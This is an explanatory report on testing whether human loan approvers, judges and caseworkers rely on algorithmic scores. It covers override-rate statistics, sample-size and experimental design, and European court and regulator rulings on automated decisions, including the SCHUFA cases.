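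Accuracy doesn't show whether the overrides were judgement or noise either. In the original data, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and staff for 46.5%. In the corrected data, the tool was right for 48.4% and staff for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which was more accurate. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in a different child-protection service, where access to an algorithm reduced racial disparities in investigations of children with low risk scores, apparently because the score helped staff correct their judgements.

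Judges' discretion widened a racial gap in bail decisions in Kentucky. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) examined 142,089 cases from before and after the state began recommending lenient bail, meaning release without money bail, for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. The recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. With the recommendation in place, Black defendants were 9.3 points less likely than white defendants to receive lenient bail. The gap would have been 3.3 points if judges had always followed the recommendation, because Black defendants had higher risk scores on average.

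Most of the racial difference in the reform's effect arose between judges. When Albright allowed each judge to respond differently to the reform, the difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges whose share of Black defendants was 10 percentage points higher responded about 4 points less to the recommendation. These departures were systematic rather than noise, but they may have had little to do with the merits of individual cases. An analyst who runs ExpertTest should therefore match cases within the same approver or court where possible. Otherwise, a difference between courts in both leniency and reoffending could be mistaken for insight into individual cases.

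A later version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) lowers the main estimate for borderline cases from a 50% increase in lenient bail to 30–40%. The reform also required judges to consider risk levels, and the 50% figure included the effect of that change. Albright estimates that judges had considered risk levels in only about 80% of cases before the reform. The 2024 racial estimates do not separate this effect from the effect of the recommendations, and the later version's abstract and conclusion do not mention those estimates.

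### When outcomes are missing or misleading

An ordinary lender cannot run ExpertTest on its own log. Every informative pair contains one approved and one refused applicant, and the lender never learns whether the refused one would have repaid. McKay points out in her account of the Kentucky study that mistakes are visible only after a lenient choice.

Angelova and colleagues had the same problem with detained defendants, who had no chance to miss a hearing or reoffend. They used the fact that courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar people. The lender could copy the idea for applicants who score in the low sixties. Imagine that three approvers grant 70%, 80% and 90% of these applications, and that 10%, 12% and 14% of their approved borrowers default. The trend points to a default rate of 16% if someone approved everybody. The applicants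 refused by the approver who grants 80% must then have had a default rate of

(16% − 0.8 × 12%) ÷ 0.2 = 32%.

People refused at random would have had a default rate of 16%, so this approver's refusals contain information about default risk. Angelova and colleagues go further by comparing each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that a strict judge does not look skilled merely for releasing fewer people.

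The method depends on extending the trend only a short way. This is reasonable above the lender's cut-off, where approvers grant 98.6% of applications. Below the cut-off they grant 6.7%, so extending the trend to 100% is mostly guesswork. The lender could instead approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, accepting some extra defaults to learn how often such applicants repay.

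The credit bureau's data used in the six-pair example are cheaper but can mislead, because refused applicants often borrow elsewhere at higher interest, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose an approver decides at random among applicants who would default 20% of the time on the lender's own terms, but 28% of the time on the more expensive loan. The approver would appear to be right in about 61 of every 100 informative pairs. With 100 such pairs, the test would probably detect judgement where there was none. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for decisions that affect outcomes. The child-abuse hotline has a similar problem. The county uses events such as a child's removal from home to check whether an investigation was needed, but the investigation can itself lead to the removal.

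Some decisions have no agreed outcome to check against. The hotline staff did not see their task as predicting the outcome the tool predicts, and Stapleton and colleagues compare scoring them on that outcome to judging players at a game they are not playing. Similarly, a lender that allows hardship loans may want approvers to accept a higher risk of default for a family facing eviction. Such an approval can be a considered judgement even if the borrower defaults, but ExpertTest would count it as an error. The analyst would have to ask experienced colleagues to review the file without seeing the score, and their disagreements would limit how much the review could prove.

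The test also gives no information about approvers who never depart from the score. If applicants with the same score always receive the same decision, no swap changes anything, and the p-value depends entirely on how the program breaks ties. A high p-value then does not mean that the approvers tried to use judgement and failed. At the invented lender, matching on the score leaves at most 300 pairs with different decisions, because each such pair requires its own override and there are only 300. Many of those pairs would then drop out because both applicants repaid.

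## How many cases and overrides does the test need?

The lender's 10,000 applications contain only 300 overrides. The answers to most questions about its approvers depend on those 300, because agreement looks the same in the log whether or not an approver reads the file. An analyst planning a test should start by counting overrides.

### One approver with 15 overrides

An approver with the average 15 overrides in 500 cases has an observed override rate of 3%. The true rate, which the same habits would produce over many similar applications, could be quite different, with a 95% interval from about 1.7% to 4.9%. An approver with a true rate of 1.7% would have 15 or more overrides in 500 cases only 2.5% of the time, and one with a true rate of 4.9% would have 15 or fewer equally rarely.

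Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson interval. The textbook formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives 1.5% to 4.5%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, show that the textbook formula is unreliable, especially for rare events. If the true rate is 0.5%, its "95%" interval contains that rate 94.5% of the time with 591 cases but only 79.2% of the time with 592. With no overrides, it gives an interval of zero width. Brown and colleagues also consider the Clopper–Pearson interval wastefully wide and prefer alternatives such as the Wilson interval. For this approver, the Wilson interval runs from 1.8% to 4.9%, so using it instead of Clopper–Pearson makes little difference.

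Extra cases help only if they include more overrides. For an approver with 15 overrides in 5,000 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the override rate is about 0.17% to 0.49%, so the upper limit is nearly three times the lower one. With k overrides, the margin of error is roughly 1.96/√k times the override rate, which is 51% of the rate for 15 overrides, 25% for 60 and 11% for 300.

This makes it hard to rank approvers. If one has 15 overrides in 500 cases and another has 25, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 11% of the time. Separating the two kinds of override leaves even fewer of each to compare. The average approver refuses 5 of 350 applications above the cut-off, a rate with an interval of about 0.5% to 3.3%. Approver 12 refuses 60 of 350, or about 17%, and stands out clearly from colleagues who refuse 0.6%.

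### An approver who never overrides

Suppose an approver has decided 100 cases without an override. If the true override rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 2.95%, the upper 95% confidence limit. The usual shortcut is the rule of three, which approximates this limit as 3/n for n cases, here 3%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples of more than 30 in which nobody has had a suspected side effect. The rule works only at the 95% level, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* prefers a formula that allows other levels. At 99%, solving (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.01 raises the limit to 4.5%.

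An approver with no overrides in 100 cases may therefore still have the lender's ordinary override rate. If all 20 approvers have a true rate of 3%, each has a 4.8% chance of showing no overrides in 100 cases, so on average about one of them will. A manager who disciplined that person for copying the score would be punishing them for a chance result. At the same 3% rate, the chance of no overrides in 500 cases is about one in four million, so luck is no longer a plausible explanation.

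*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for the events they did not find. For example, an approver who edits applicants' incomes until the recommendation changes will never appear to override it.

### Why 10,000 cases may count as 900

The calculations so far treat each decision as separate evidence about one approver. If the analyst wants to know how approvers in general behave, 500 decisions by the same person are partly repetitive, because a strict approver is strict across many decisions. The intra-cluster correlation measures this as the share of the total variation that comes from differences between approvers. With an override rate of 3%, a correlation of 0.02 means that approvers' true rates have a standard deviation of about 2.4 percentage points.

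The correlation looks negligible, but its effect grows with the number of cases per approver. The design effect is the factor by which it inflates the variance of an estimate:

design effect = 1 + (500 − 1) × 0.02 = 10.98.

The lender's 10,000 cases carry as much information as 10,000/10.98, or about 900, independent ones. An analyst who ignored this would put the overall override rate between 2.7% and 3.3%, but the range should be about 1.9% to 4.1%. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* gives an example where a correlation of only 0.01 with 1,000 cases per group makes standard errors 3.3 times as large.

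If each approver decided another 500 cases, the log would double, but the effective number of cases would rise only from 911 to 953. With 20 approvers, that number could never exceed 1,000. Adding 20 more approvers with 500 cases each would double the effective number. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* likewise says the number of groups usually matters more than their size. It gives correlations of 0.01 to 0.10 as typical for teaching interventions. At 0.10, the lender's log would be equivalent to fewer than 200 independent cases.

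Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that the need for this correction depends on how researchers chose the groups and assigned the treatment. If the lender tosses a coin for each application to decide whether to show the score, and wants to know only about its present 20 approvers, the correction is unnecessary because their habits affect both arms equally. If it shows scores to ten approvers and hides them from the other ten, it needs the correction because it has 20 units to compare rather than 10,000. It also needs the correction if the 20 are a sample from a much larger staff and it wants a conclusion about everyone.

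### Rules that are too small to find

A decision tree's minimum leaf size, the fewest cases allowed at each endpoint, also limits what an analyst can find. A minimum of 200 hides the guarantor rule, which covers 180 applications. With about 1,100 more applications in the same mix, the rule would cover 200 and the tree could find it, even if the approvers behaved no differently. Cross-validation makes the problem worse because training on four fifths of the log leaves about 144 guarantor cases, so even a minimum of 150 would hide the rule.

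If a decision rule covers 180 cases and 83% of them were approved, the 95% interval for the approval rate runs from about 77% to 88%, which is narrow enough to establish the rule. A leaf of 20 cases with 17 approvals has a similar rate, but its interval runs from 62% to 97%. Small leaves can also have no exceptions by chance. If approvers override 3% of the time, a leaf of 50 cases has a 22% chance of containing no overrides.

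The analyst should decide the size of the smallest exception that would matter to the lender and set the minimum below that. With a minimum of 100, the tree would include the guarantor rule but miss a custom that affects only 60 applicants, so the absence of such a custom from the tree would not be evidence that none exists.

The number of overrides also limits how many columns an analyst can use to predict them. A common rule of thumb is at least ten outcomes for each factor examined, according to *The 'double whammy' of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction*. By that rule, the lender's 300 overrides would support 30 columns, and one approver's 15 would support one. Uncommon factors need more data. In the paper's example, an outcome affects 1% of people without a risk factor and 2% of people with it. Detecting that difference with 90% power takes over 5,000 people if half of them have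 the factor, and over 14,000 if a tenth do. Only 6% of the lender's applicants have a guarantor, although the effect of having one below the cut-off is far larger than the effect in that example.

Newer guidance replaces the fixed ratio with a formula:

n = columns ÷ [(S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S)].

S is the shrinkage factor, usually set at 0.9, so the patterns the model learns should be about 90% as strong in new data. R² (the Cox–Snell version) is the model's expected explanatory power. For an outcome that occurs in 3% of cases, R² cannot exceed about 0.24. If the analyst expects a fifth of that maximum, the formula requires about 185 cases per column. Ten columns then need 1,850 cases, with some 56 overrides, and one approver's 500 cases are enough for only two columns. If overrides are harder to predict and the expected R² is a twentieth of the maximum, ten columns need about 7,600 cases.

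Published sample size calculations are worth redoing. *Integration of digital physicalomics and dual-fluid metabolomics flux ratios*, a study of kidney disease, reports that 15 columns with an R² of 0.25 need 255 patients, but the formula it uses gives 461, and the study had only 282. *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models* reviewed 119 medical studies and found that nine justified their sample size. Of the 94 for which the reviewers could calculate a minimum, 73% fell below it.

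*Applied pharmacogenetics to predict response to treatment of first psychotic episode* sets out two further criteria from the same guidance. The first limits how much the model's apparent explanatory power may exceed its real power. The second requires estimating the overall frequency of the outcome to within 5 percentage points, a margin too wide to be useful for a 3% override rate. Estimating that rate to within half a percentage point takes about 4,500 independent cases. All these figures are for regression models, and a tree that searches many possible thresholds probably needs more.

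### How large an experiment must be

An experiment on the score effect has a different limit, because both approvals and refusals are informative if the lender randomises what approvers see. Suppose approvers grant 50% of a group of applications when the screen recommends refusal, and the lender wants to detect a rise to 55% when it recommends approval. With a 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size, the number per arm is

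(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,560.

Halving the effect to 2.5 points quadruples the required sample to about 6,270 per arm. Detecting a rise from 40% to 70%, as in the earlier example of two competing models, takes only about 40 per arm. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) recommends doing such calculations before an experiment, to see whether it has a reasonable chance of finding an effect of the expected size.

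Only applications on which the two models disagree count towards the total. The 1,500 in the earlier example give 750 per arm, enough to detect a difference of about 7 points. To detect 5 points, the lender would need about 20,800 applications. If the experiment is over, the analyst should report the smallest effect it could have detected. *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021) warns that calculating power from the observed effect is often unreliable.

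A test on ordinary logs needs far more cases than an experiment. *Sample size and power calculations for causal inference of observational studies* (2025) finds that formulas designed for randomised trials often leave observational studies severely underpowered, because they ignore how strongly the confounders are related to the treatment and the outcome. If the case facts explain 99% of the variation in the score, as in the earlier example, the test needs roughly 312,000 cases instead of the experiment's 3,120.

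### Counting only the cases near the cut-off

In a comparison of approval rates on either side of the cut-off, an applicant with a score of 95 contributes almost nothing. Swartzentruber and Kaizar (2022), in *Small Study Regression Discontinuity Designs*, therefore propose measuring the size of such a study by the number of cases within a certain distance of the cut-off. The distance is 0.9 times the spread of the scores, divided by the fifth root of the number of cases. If the spread at the lender is 20 points, the distance is

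0.9 × 20 ÷ 10,000^(1/5) ≈ 2.9 points.

This covers scores from 58 to 62. If applicants are spread evenly within the five-point bands used earlier, 720 of the 10,000 score in this range, or 36 per approver.

Even these cases carry less information than the same number in an experiment, because the analyst has to separate the jump at 60 from the ordinary rise in approvals with the score. If scores are spread evenly and the cut-off is in the middle, the score explains 75% of the variation in the recommendation. Only the remaining quarter helps to measure the jump, so the design needs four times as many cases as an experiment. *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education Evaluations* (2008) gives this multiple, and a multiple of 2.75 for scores that follow a bell curve.

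Using data from four published studies, Deke and Dragoset (2012), in *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education*, reached a much higher estimate of 9 to 17 times as many cases. They attribute the higher estimate mainly to the choice of how far from the cut-off to look. At those ratios, detecting a jump from 50% to 55% would take 28,000 to 53,000 applications. But a jump from 30% to 85% would be obvious in the lender's existing log.

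### Twelve groups and three significant results

An analyst who finds no overall effect may look for one in smaller groups. The admissions experiment, whose pooled effect was 0.42 percentage points, shows why this is risky. Lee and colleagues grouped applicants by which model scored them higher and by the gap between the two scores. The effects below are in percentage points, and a positive number means officers admitted more applicants when they saw the higher score.

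| Gap between scores | One-year model higher: applications | Effect | p-value | Two-year model higher: applications | Effect | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,178 | −0.7 | 0.33 | 3,197 | −0.3 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 1,981 | +1.1 | 0.26 | 1,899 | +1.4 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 1,099 | +3.7 | 0.001 | 1,114 | +1.0 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 583 | −2.8 | 0.052 | 573 | +3.7 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 211 | −3.8 | 0.10 | 251 | −4.7 | 0.013 |
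| 6 | 82 | +2.4 | 0.33 | 82 | 0.0 | 1.00 |

By the paper's definition, the one-year model's effect at a gap of three is positive, because officers admitted 5.31% of applicants when they saw the higher score and 1.57% when they saw the lower one. The paper prints the effects for this model with the opposite signs.

Three of the twelve groups are significant at the 5% level, two with positive effects and one with a negative effect. If the score had no effect in any group, twelve independent tests would produce at least one significant result 46% of the time, but three or more only about 2% of the time, so chance alone is a somewhat unlikely explanation. However, the p-values in the smaller groups are doubtful. The negative result at a gap of five comes from six admissions among about 127 applicants and none among the other 124. An exact test gives a p-value of about 0.03 instead of 0.013.

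The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.4%. Only the group with a gap of three and a higher one-year score passes. An officer who followed the score should respond more to a gap of five than to a gap of three, yet both effects at five are negative. This makes a real influence unlikely but does not rule it out.

The sign error also affects the result for applicants who got a 9 or 10 from at least one model. The published average effect for them is −0.5 points, but the admission rates in the paper's table imply about +0.5, and the effect is positive in both groups where it is significant. The standard error is about 1 point, so this average is still compatible with no effect.

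### Showing that an effect is negligible

A lender that wants to show its approvers do not follow the score needs more than a non-significant result, because a small experiment could miss even a large effect. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends choosing in advance the smallest effect that would matter, then testing whether the data rule it out.

The usual way to show that an effect is negligible is to run two one-sided tests. If the lender regards anything under 5 percentage points as negligible, one test must reject an effect of +5 points or higher, and the other must reject an effect of −5 points or lower. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains an equivalent shortcut: check whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the two limits.

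Suppose the lender's experiment finds approval rates of 50% and 51%. With 750 applications per arm, the 90% interval runs from −3.2 to +5.2 points, so the result is inconclusive. With 1,720 per arm, the same difference has an interval of −1.8 to +3.8, and the lender can rule out an effect of 5 points. If the true effect were zero, about 1,710 per arm would give the lender an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point effect. Tomek and colleagues point out that an effect can be statistically significant but negligible in a very large sample.

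The choice of limits can decide the answer. In the admissions experiment, the 90% interval runs from about −0.1 to +0.96 percentage points, which fits within limits of ±1 point but not ±0.5. Since officers admitted only about 4% of these applicants, a limit of 1 point would treat a change of about a quarter in an applicant's chances as negligible. Choosing the limits after seeing the interval could make almost any small study look reassuring.

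### Combining approvers and years

Pooling the data from all 20 approvers raises the number of overrides from 15 to 300, but the resulting rule may not describe how any individual approver decides. Approver 12 accounts for 60 of the 100 refusals above the cut-off, so a rule mined from those refusals would mostly describe that one person.

An analyst can estimate an approver's override rate with a weighted average of the approver's own rate and the group's. With a correlation of 0.02, the approver's own rate gets a weight of 91% after 500 cases and about 50% after 50. A new approver with no overrides in 50 cases would have an estimated rate of 1.5%, halfway between zero and the group's 3%. This is a better guess than either figure if the new approver does the same kind of work as the others.

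Pooling over time causes a similar problem. Suppose approvers made 250 overrides in the first 5,000 applications and 50 in the last 5,000, after the lender introduced a target for decisions per hour. The pooled rate is 3%, but the rate was 5% in the first period and 1% in the second. The simple interval of 2.7% to 3.3% contains neither rate, and adding more years would narrow it around an average that didn't apply in either period.

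The change is clear in the whole office's log but hard to see in one approver's. If an approver made 11 overrides in one period and 4 in another of equal length, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 12% of the time. The analyst should therefore look for changes in the pooled log first, starting with the dates when the lender changed its model, cut-off, policy or workload. If the override rate or the mined rule differs before and after such a date, the two periods need separate analyses, each with fewer overrides.

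## What proof do courts and regulators ask for?

When a bank refuses someone a loan, that person's legal rights may depend on how much the bank relied on a score. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. A lender whose approvers sign every refusal can argue that Article 22 does not apply because a person made the decision. Courts and regulators have so far mostly assessed this argument without statistics.

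### When the score is itself the decision

The leading case concerns SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells scores to banks and other companies. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA gave her the score, 85.96%, and a general description of its method, but withheld the rest as a business secret. Although the bank had formally made the decision and SCHUFA had only supplied the score, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person.

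The CJEU answers legal questions from national courts, so it did not investigate how strongly banks rely on SCHUFA scores. It took the facts from the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which had referred the case. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) traces the key finding, that a low score leads to refusal "in almost all cases", to the Wiesbaden court's description. The CJEU also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation from the agency, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

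An analyst could test the Wiesbaden court's description against a log. Suppose the invented lender buys its scores from an agency and refuses 2,800 of the 3,000 applicants below the cut-off, or 93%. This refusal rate differs from the agreement rate, which also counts applicants above the cut-off. If the lender also refused half of the applicants above the cut-off, agreement would fall from 97% to 63%, but the refusal rate for low scores would still be 93%.

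According to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, the Wiesbaden court also observed that a low score almost always led to refusal, even when the loan otherwise looked worthwhile. This is better evidence of influence because it concerns cases where the score and the other facts conflict. The same observation would not hold for the invented lender, whose approvers grant 83% of low-scoring applications that have a guarantor.

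The same score can be a decision at a bank with a strict cut-off but not at a bank that weighs it against other facts, so an analyst should calculate the refusal rate separately for each recipient of the score. Verfassungsblog points out that the scoring agency has to inform people before it processes their data, when it may not know how the recipient will use the score.

The Wiesbaden court has since ruled on the original dispute. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that the court found, in a 137-page decision, that SCHUFA violated the woman's right of access by not explaining the factors and weights behind her 85.96% score.

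### How German courts disagreed about proof

The CJEU left it to national courts to decide whether a score had played a determining role. Several German regional courts, which hear such cases first, accepted fairly general evidence. PayTechLaw reports that in May 2024 the Leipzig court considered an abstract risk of decisive influence enough. In March 2025 the Bamberg court relied on the score's commercial use and on letters from banks, and awarded the claimant €1,000.

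In LG Bayreuth's *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025* (2025), the court presumed that SCHUFA's scores have decisive influence because SCHUFA is central to the credit market and companies pay for the scores. SCHUFA could have rebutted the presumption but, in the court's view, failed to. Payment is weak evidence, since a bank might pay for a score and treat it as one factor among many. The claimant's stronger evidence was specific loan refusals, some of which mentioned the score. The judgment also describes how SCHUFA adjusts its basic score to the recipient's industry and the type of deal, so an analyst would need the adjusted score the bank received.

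The higher regional courts in Munich (February 2025) and Nuremberg (June 2025) wanted proof about the individual decision. According to the headnotes to the Nuremberg ruling, *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), a mere possibility or abstract danger of influence is not enough. OLG München's *Hinweisbeschluss v. 14.07.2025* (2025) required claimants to show concretely that a decision in their own case had rested entirely, or at least decisively, on the score.

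These courts refused to presume decisive influence partly because German law requires lenders to consider other facts, such as income and assets. But that duty does not prove that anyone at the bank gave those facts much weight. According to PayTechLaw, lawyers dispute how strict the duty is for very small loans and "buy now, pay later" offers.

On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) overturned orders against SCHUFA and sent the cases back to the higher regional court in Dresden. That court had ordered SCHUFA to give four people more information, including how it weighted its criteria. Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* (2026) explains that the Dresden court had not established whether each person's score had decisively influenced a company's decision about a contract.

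Claimants must in principle prove that the score influenced the decision, but the BGH made this much easier. According to dpa-AFX's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026), they need only show that SCHUFA sent a company a score and that the company made an unfavourable decision at around the same time. A court will then presume that the score was decisive. *Neues Schufa-Urteil stärkt Schuldner* (2026) notes that SCHUFA can rebut this presumption. It also advises people to keep their application, SCHUFA's record of the score it sent and the letter of refusal, which together make a three-row event log for one case.

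In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026), the Berlin lawyer Hubrig compares the rule to thunder following lightning. She welcomes the rule because refused customers cannot see a bank's internal process. She says it reverses the burden of proof. This slightly exaggerates its effect, since claimants must still prove the sequence of events if SCHUFA disputes it.

The sequence is weak statistical evidence. The presumption would cover every refusal at the invented lender, including the 100 where the applicant scored above the cut-off and the model recommended approval. It would also cover refusals by an office that received scores but never showed them to its approvers. The rule makes more sense as a way to decide who must produce evidence, because an applicant can't obtain the lender's log, although SCHUFA may also need the lender's help to get it.

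Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) reports that a new German law, which takes effect on 20 November 2026, obliges SCHUFA to explain its calculations whether or not the person has suffered a disadvantage. Hubrig, however, expects the new rule to depend on the same threshold of decisive influence.

### A refusal within a minute

Evidence about a single decision is easier to find when software made it. An Austrian consumer applied online for a contract with the energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft, which used a score from the credit agency KSV1870. According to the privacy blog datenschutz notizen, the supplier confirmed the application and then rejected it within about a minute.

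After the consumer complained, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), reconstructed the steps and found that no person had taken part in the rejection. It concluded that KSV1870 had made an automated decision by providing a score on which the supplier decisively relied, and that no exception in Article 22 covered KSV1870. It accepted the supplier's own automated screening as necessary for the contract, but reprimanded the supplier for explaining the process poorly.

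The speed of the rejection would not have proved this without the reconstruction. Besides looking for a human step in the log, an investigator can check the workflow's settings and ask staff whether they also act outside the system. If the process is fully automated, the investigator can also rerun the same application with a higher score and compare the two decisions, which is the comparison used to define following.

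In September 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for explaining automated credit card refusals with standard phrases. That case also had no human decision-maker, and neither case establishes how much an employee must do before a decision counts as human.

Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the VwGH (2026), has also applied the CJEU's test, which requires the profiling to decisively guide the third party's conduct. The company that appealed had asked whether a person's right to information requires a concrete decision, or whether it is enough, as the company sarcastically put it, that its work might somehow, somewhere, at some time have contributed to one.

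### What regulators mean by human involvement

Regulators who assess a whole process usually look at the approver's working conditions as well as the decisions. The EDPS defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the decisions. By that definition, approver 3, who chose overrides at random, provided no meaningful oversight, even though those overrides were independent of the score. The organisation would need outcomes or careful reviews of files to show improvement, because an agreement rate does not measure it.

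The EDPS paper takes four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues. Operators need a way to intervene, enough information to evaluate the output, real authority to override it, and intentions that fit their role. An event log contains little evidence of these conditions. In Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent debt notices to welfare recipients, employees were formally responsible for checking the notices. Investigators found that many processed them without proper review, under internal policies and targets that rewarded volume. Those policies explain the approvals better than a record of the approvals could.

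When operators rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants organisations to presume that the process is automated and design their oversight accordingly. It does not say how much reliance counts as heavy, and it states that its paper offers no legal interpretation.

A later EDPS checklist includes agreement rates, override rates and reaction times among its suggested indicators, according to DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026). The law firm considers a near-absence of overrides ambiguous. It also cites the European Data Protection Board's position that the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the outcome.

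The EU AI Act mostly regulates whether people are able to oversee high-risk AI systems. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, and disregard or override their output. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Override counts alone do not show whether these requirements are met, because an approver may have the required training and authority without ever overriding a recommendation, or may override many without enough training to do it well.

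The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as assessing a person's creditworthiness, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The Act, the GDPR and the EU AI Act don't set an agreement rate above which a decision counts as automated. If a lender's approvers follow 97% of recommendations and override 3%, those figures alone therefore prove neither compliance nor a violation.

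### From a pattern to one applicant

The evidence needed depends on the claim. A regulator may ask about a lender's general practice, while a claimant usually needs to prove something about one refusal.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Low scores nearly always lead to refusal | Refusal rate below the cut-off, with the number of cases | Whether approvers responded to the score or to the facts behind it |
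| Approvers generally follow the score | A randomised experiment, or a jump in approvals at the cut-off | Which applicants the score affected |
| Software made this refusal | The recorded actor, the workflow's settings and the time of each step | Whether staff also acted outside the system |
| The score decided this refusal | The screen the approver saw, the documents they opened, their written reason and decisions on similar files | What they would have decided with a different score |
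| The approver was free to disagree | Permissions, workload, training and any rules against overrides | Whether the approver used that freedom |

The mined decision table can help with an individual claim by showing whether a refusal was unusual. If a refused applicant scored 57 and had no guarantor, the refusal fits a row in which approvers refuse 98% of cases. If the applicant had a guarantor, the refusal was unusual because approvers usually grant such applications despite the low score, and the lender should look for another reason in the file. The row does not prove what caused the refusal in either case.

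Even a good experiment can support different conclusions about a lender's general practice and about the individual. In the earlier withholding experiment, showing the score reduced approvals below the cut-off from 20% to 6.7%, or from 600 to 200 per 3,000 applications. A regulator could rely on that drop as evidence about the lender's general practice.

A person chosen at random from the 2,800 refused applicants would have a much weaker case. If the approver had not seen the score, at least 400 of them would have been approved, because seeing the score reduces approvals by 400. At most 600 would have been approved, because that is the total number of approvals without the score. The chance that seeing the score changed this person's outcome is therefore between 14% and 21%. These figures compare a low score with no score, and replacing the low score with a high one might have changed more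 decisions.

The pattern is more informative about one person if the analyst can narrow the group. Suppose that among salaried applicants with no debts who scored 58 or 59, approvers grant 90% of applications when they don't see the score and only 10% when they do. Then for every 100 such applicants whose score is shown, 90 are refused, and at least 80 of those 90 (89%) would have been approved without it. That would be strong evidence for a refused applicant in this group, provided the experiment included enough such people and nothing else in the applicant's file, such as a forged payslip, explains the refusal.
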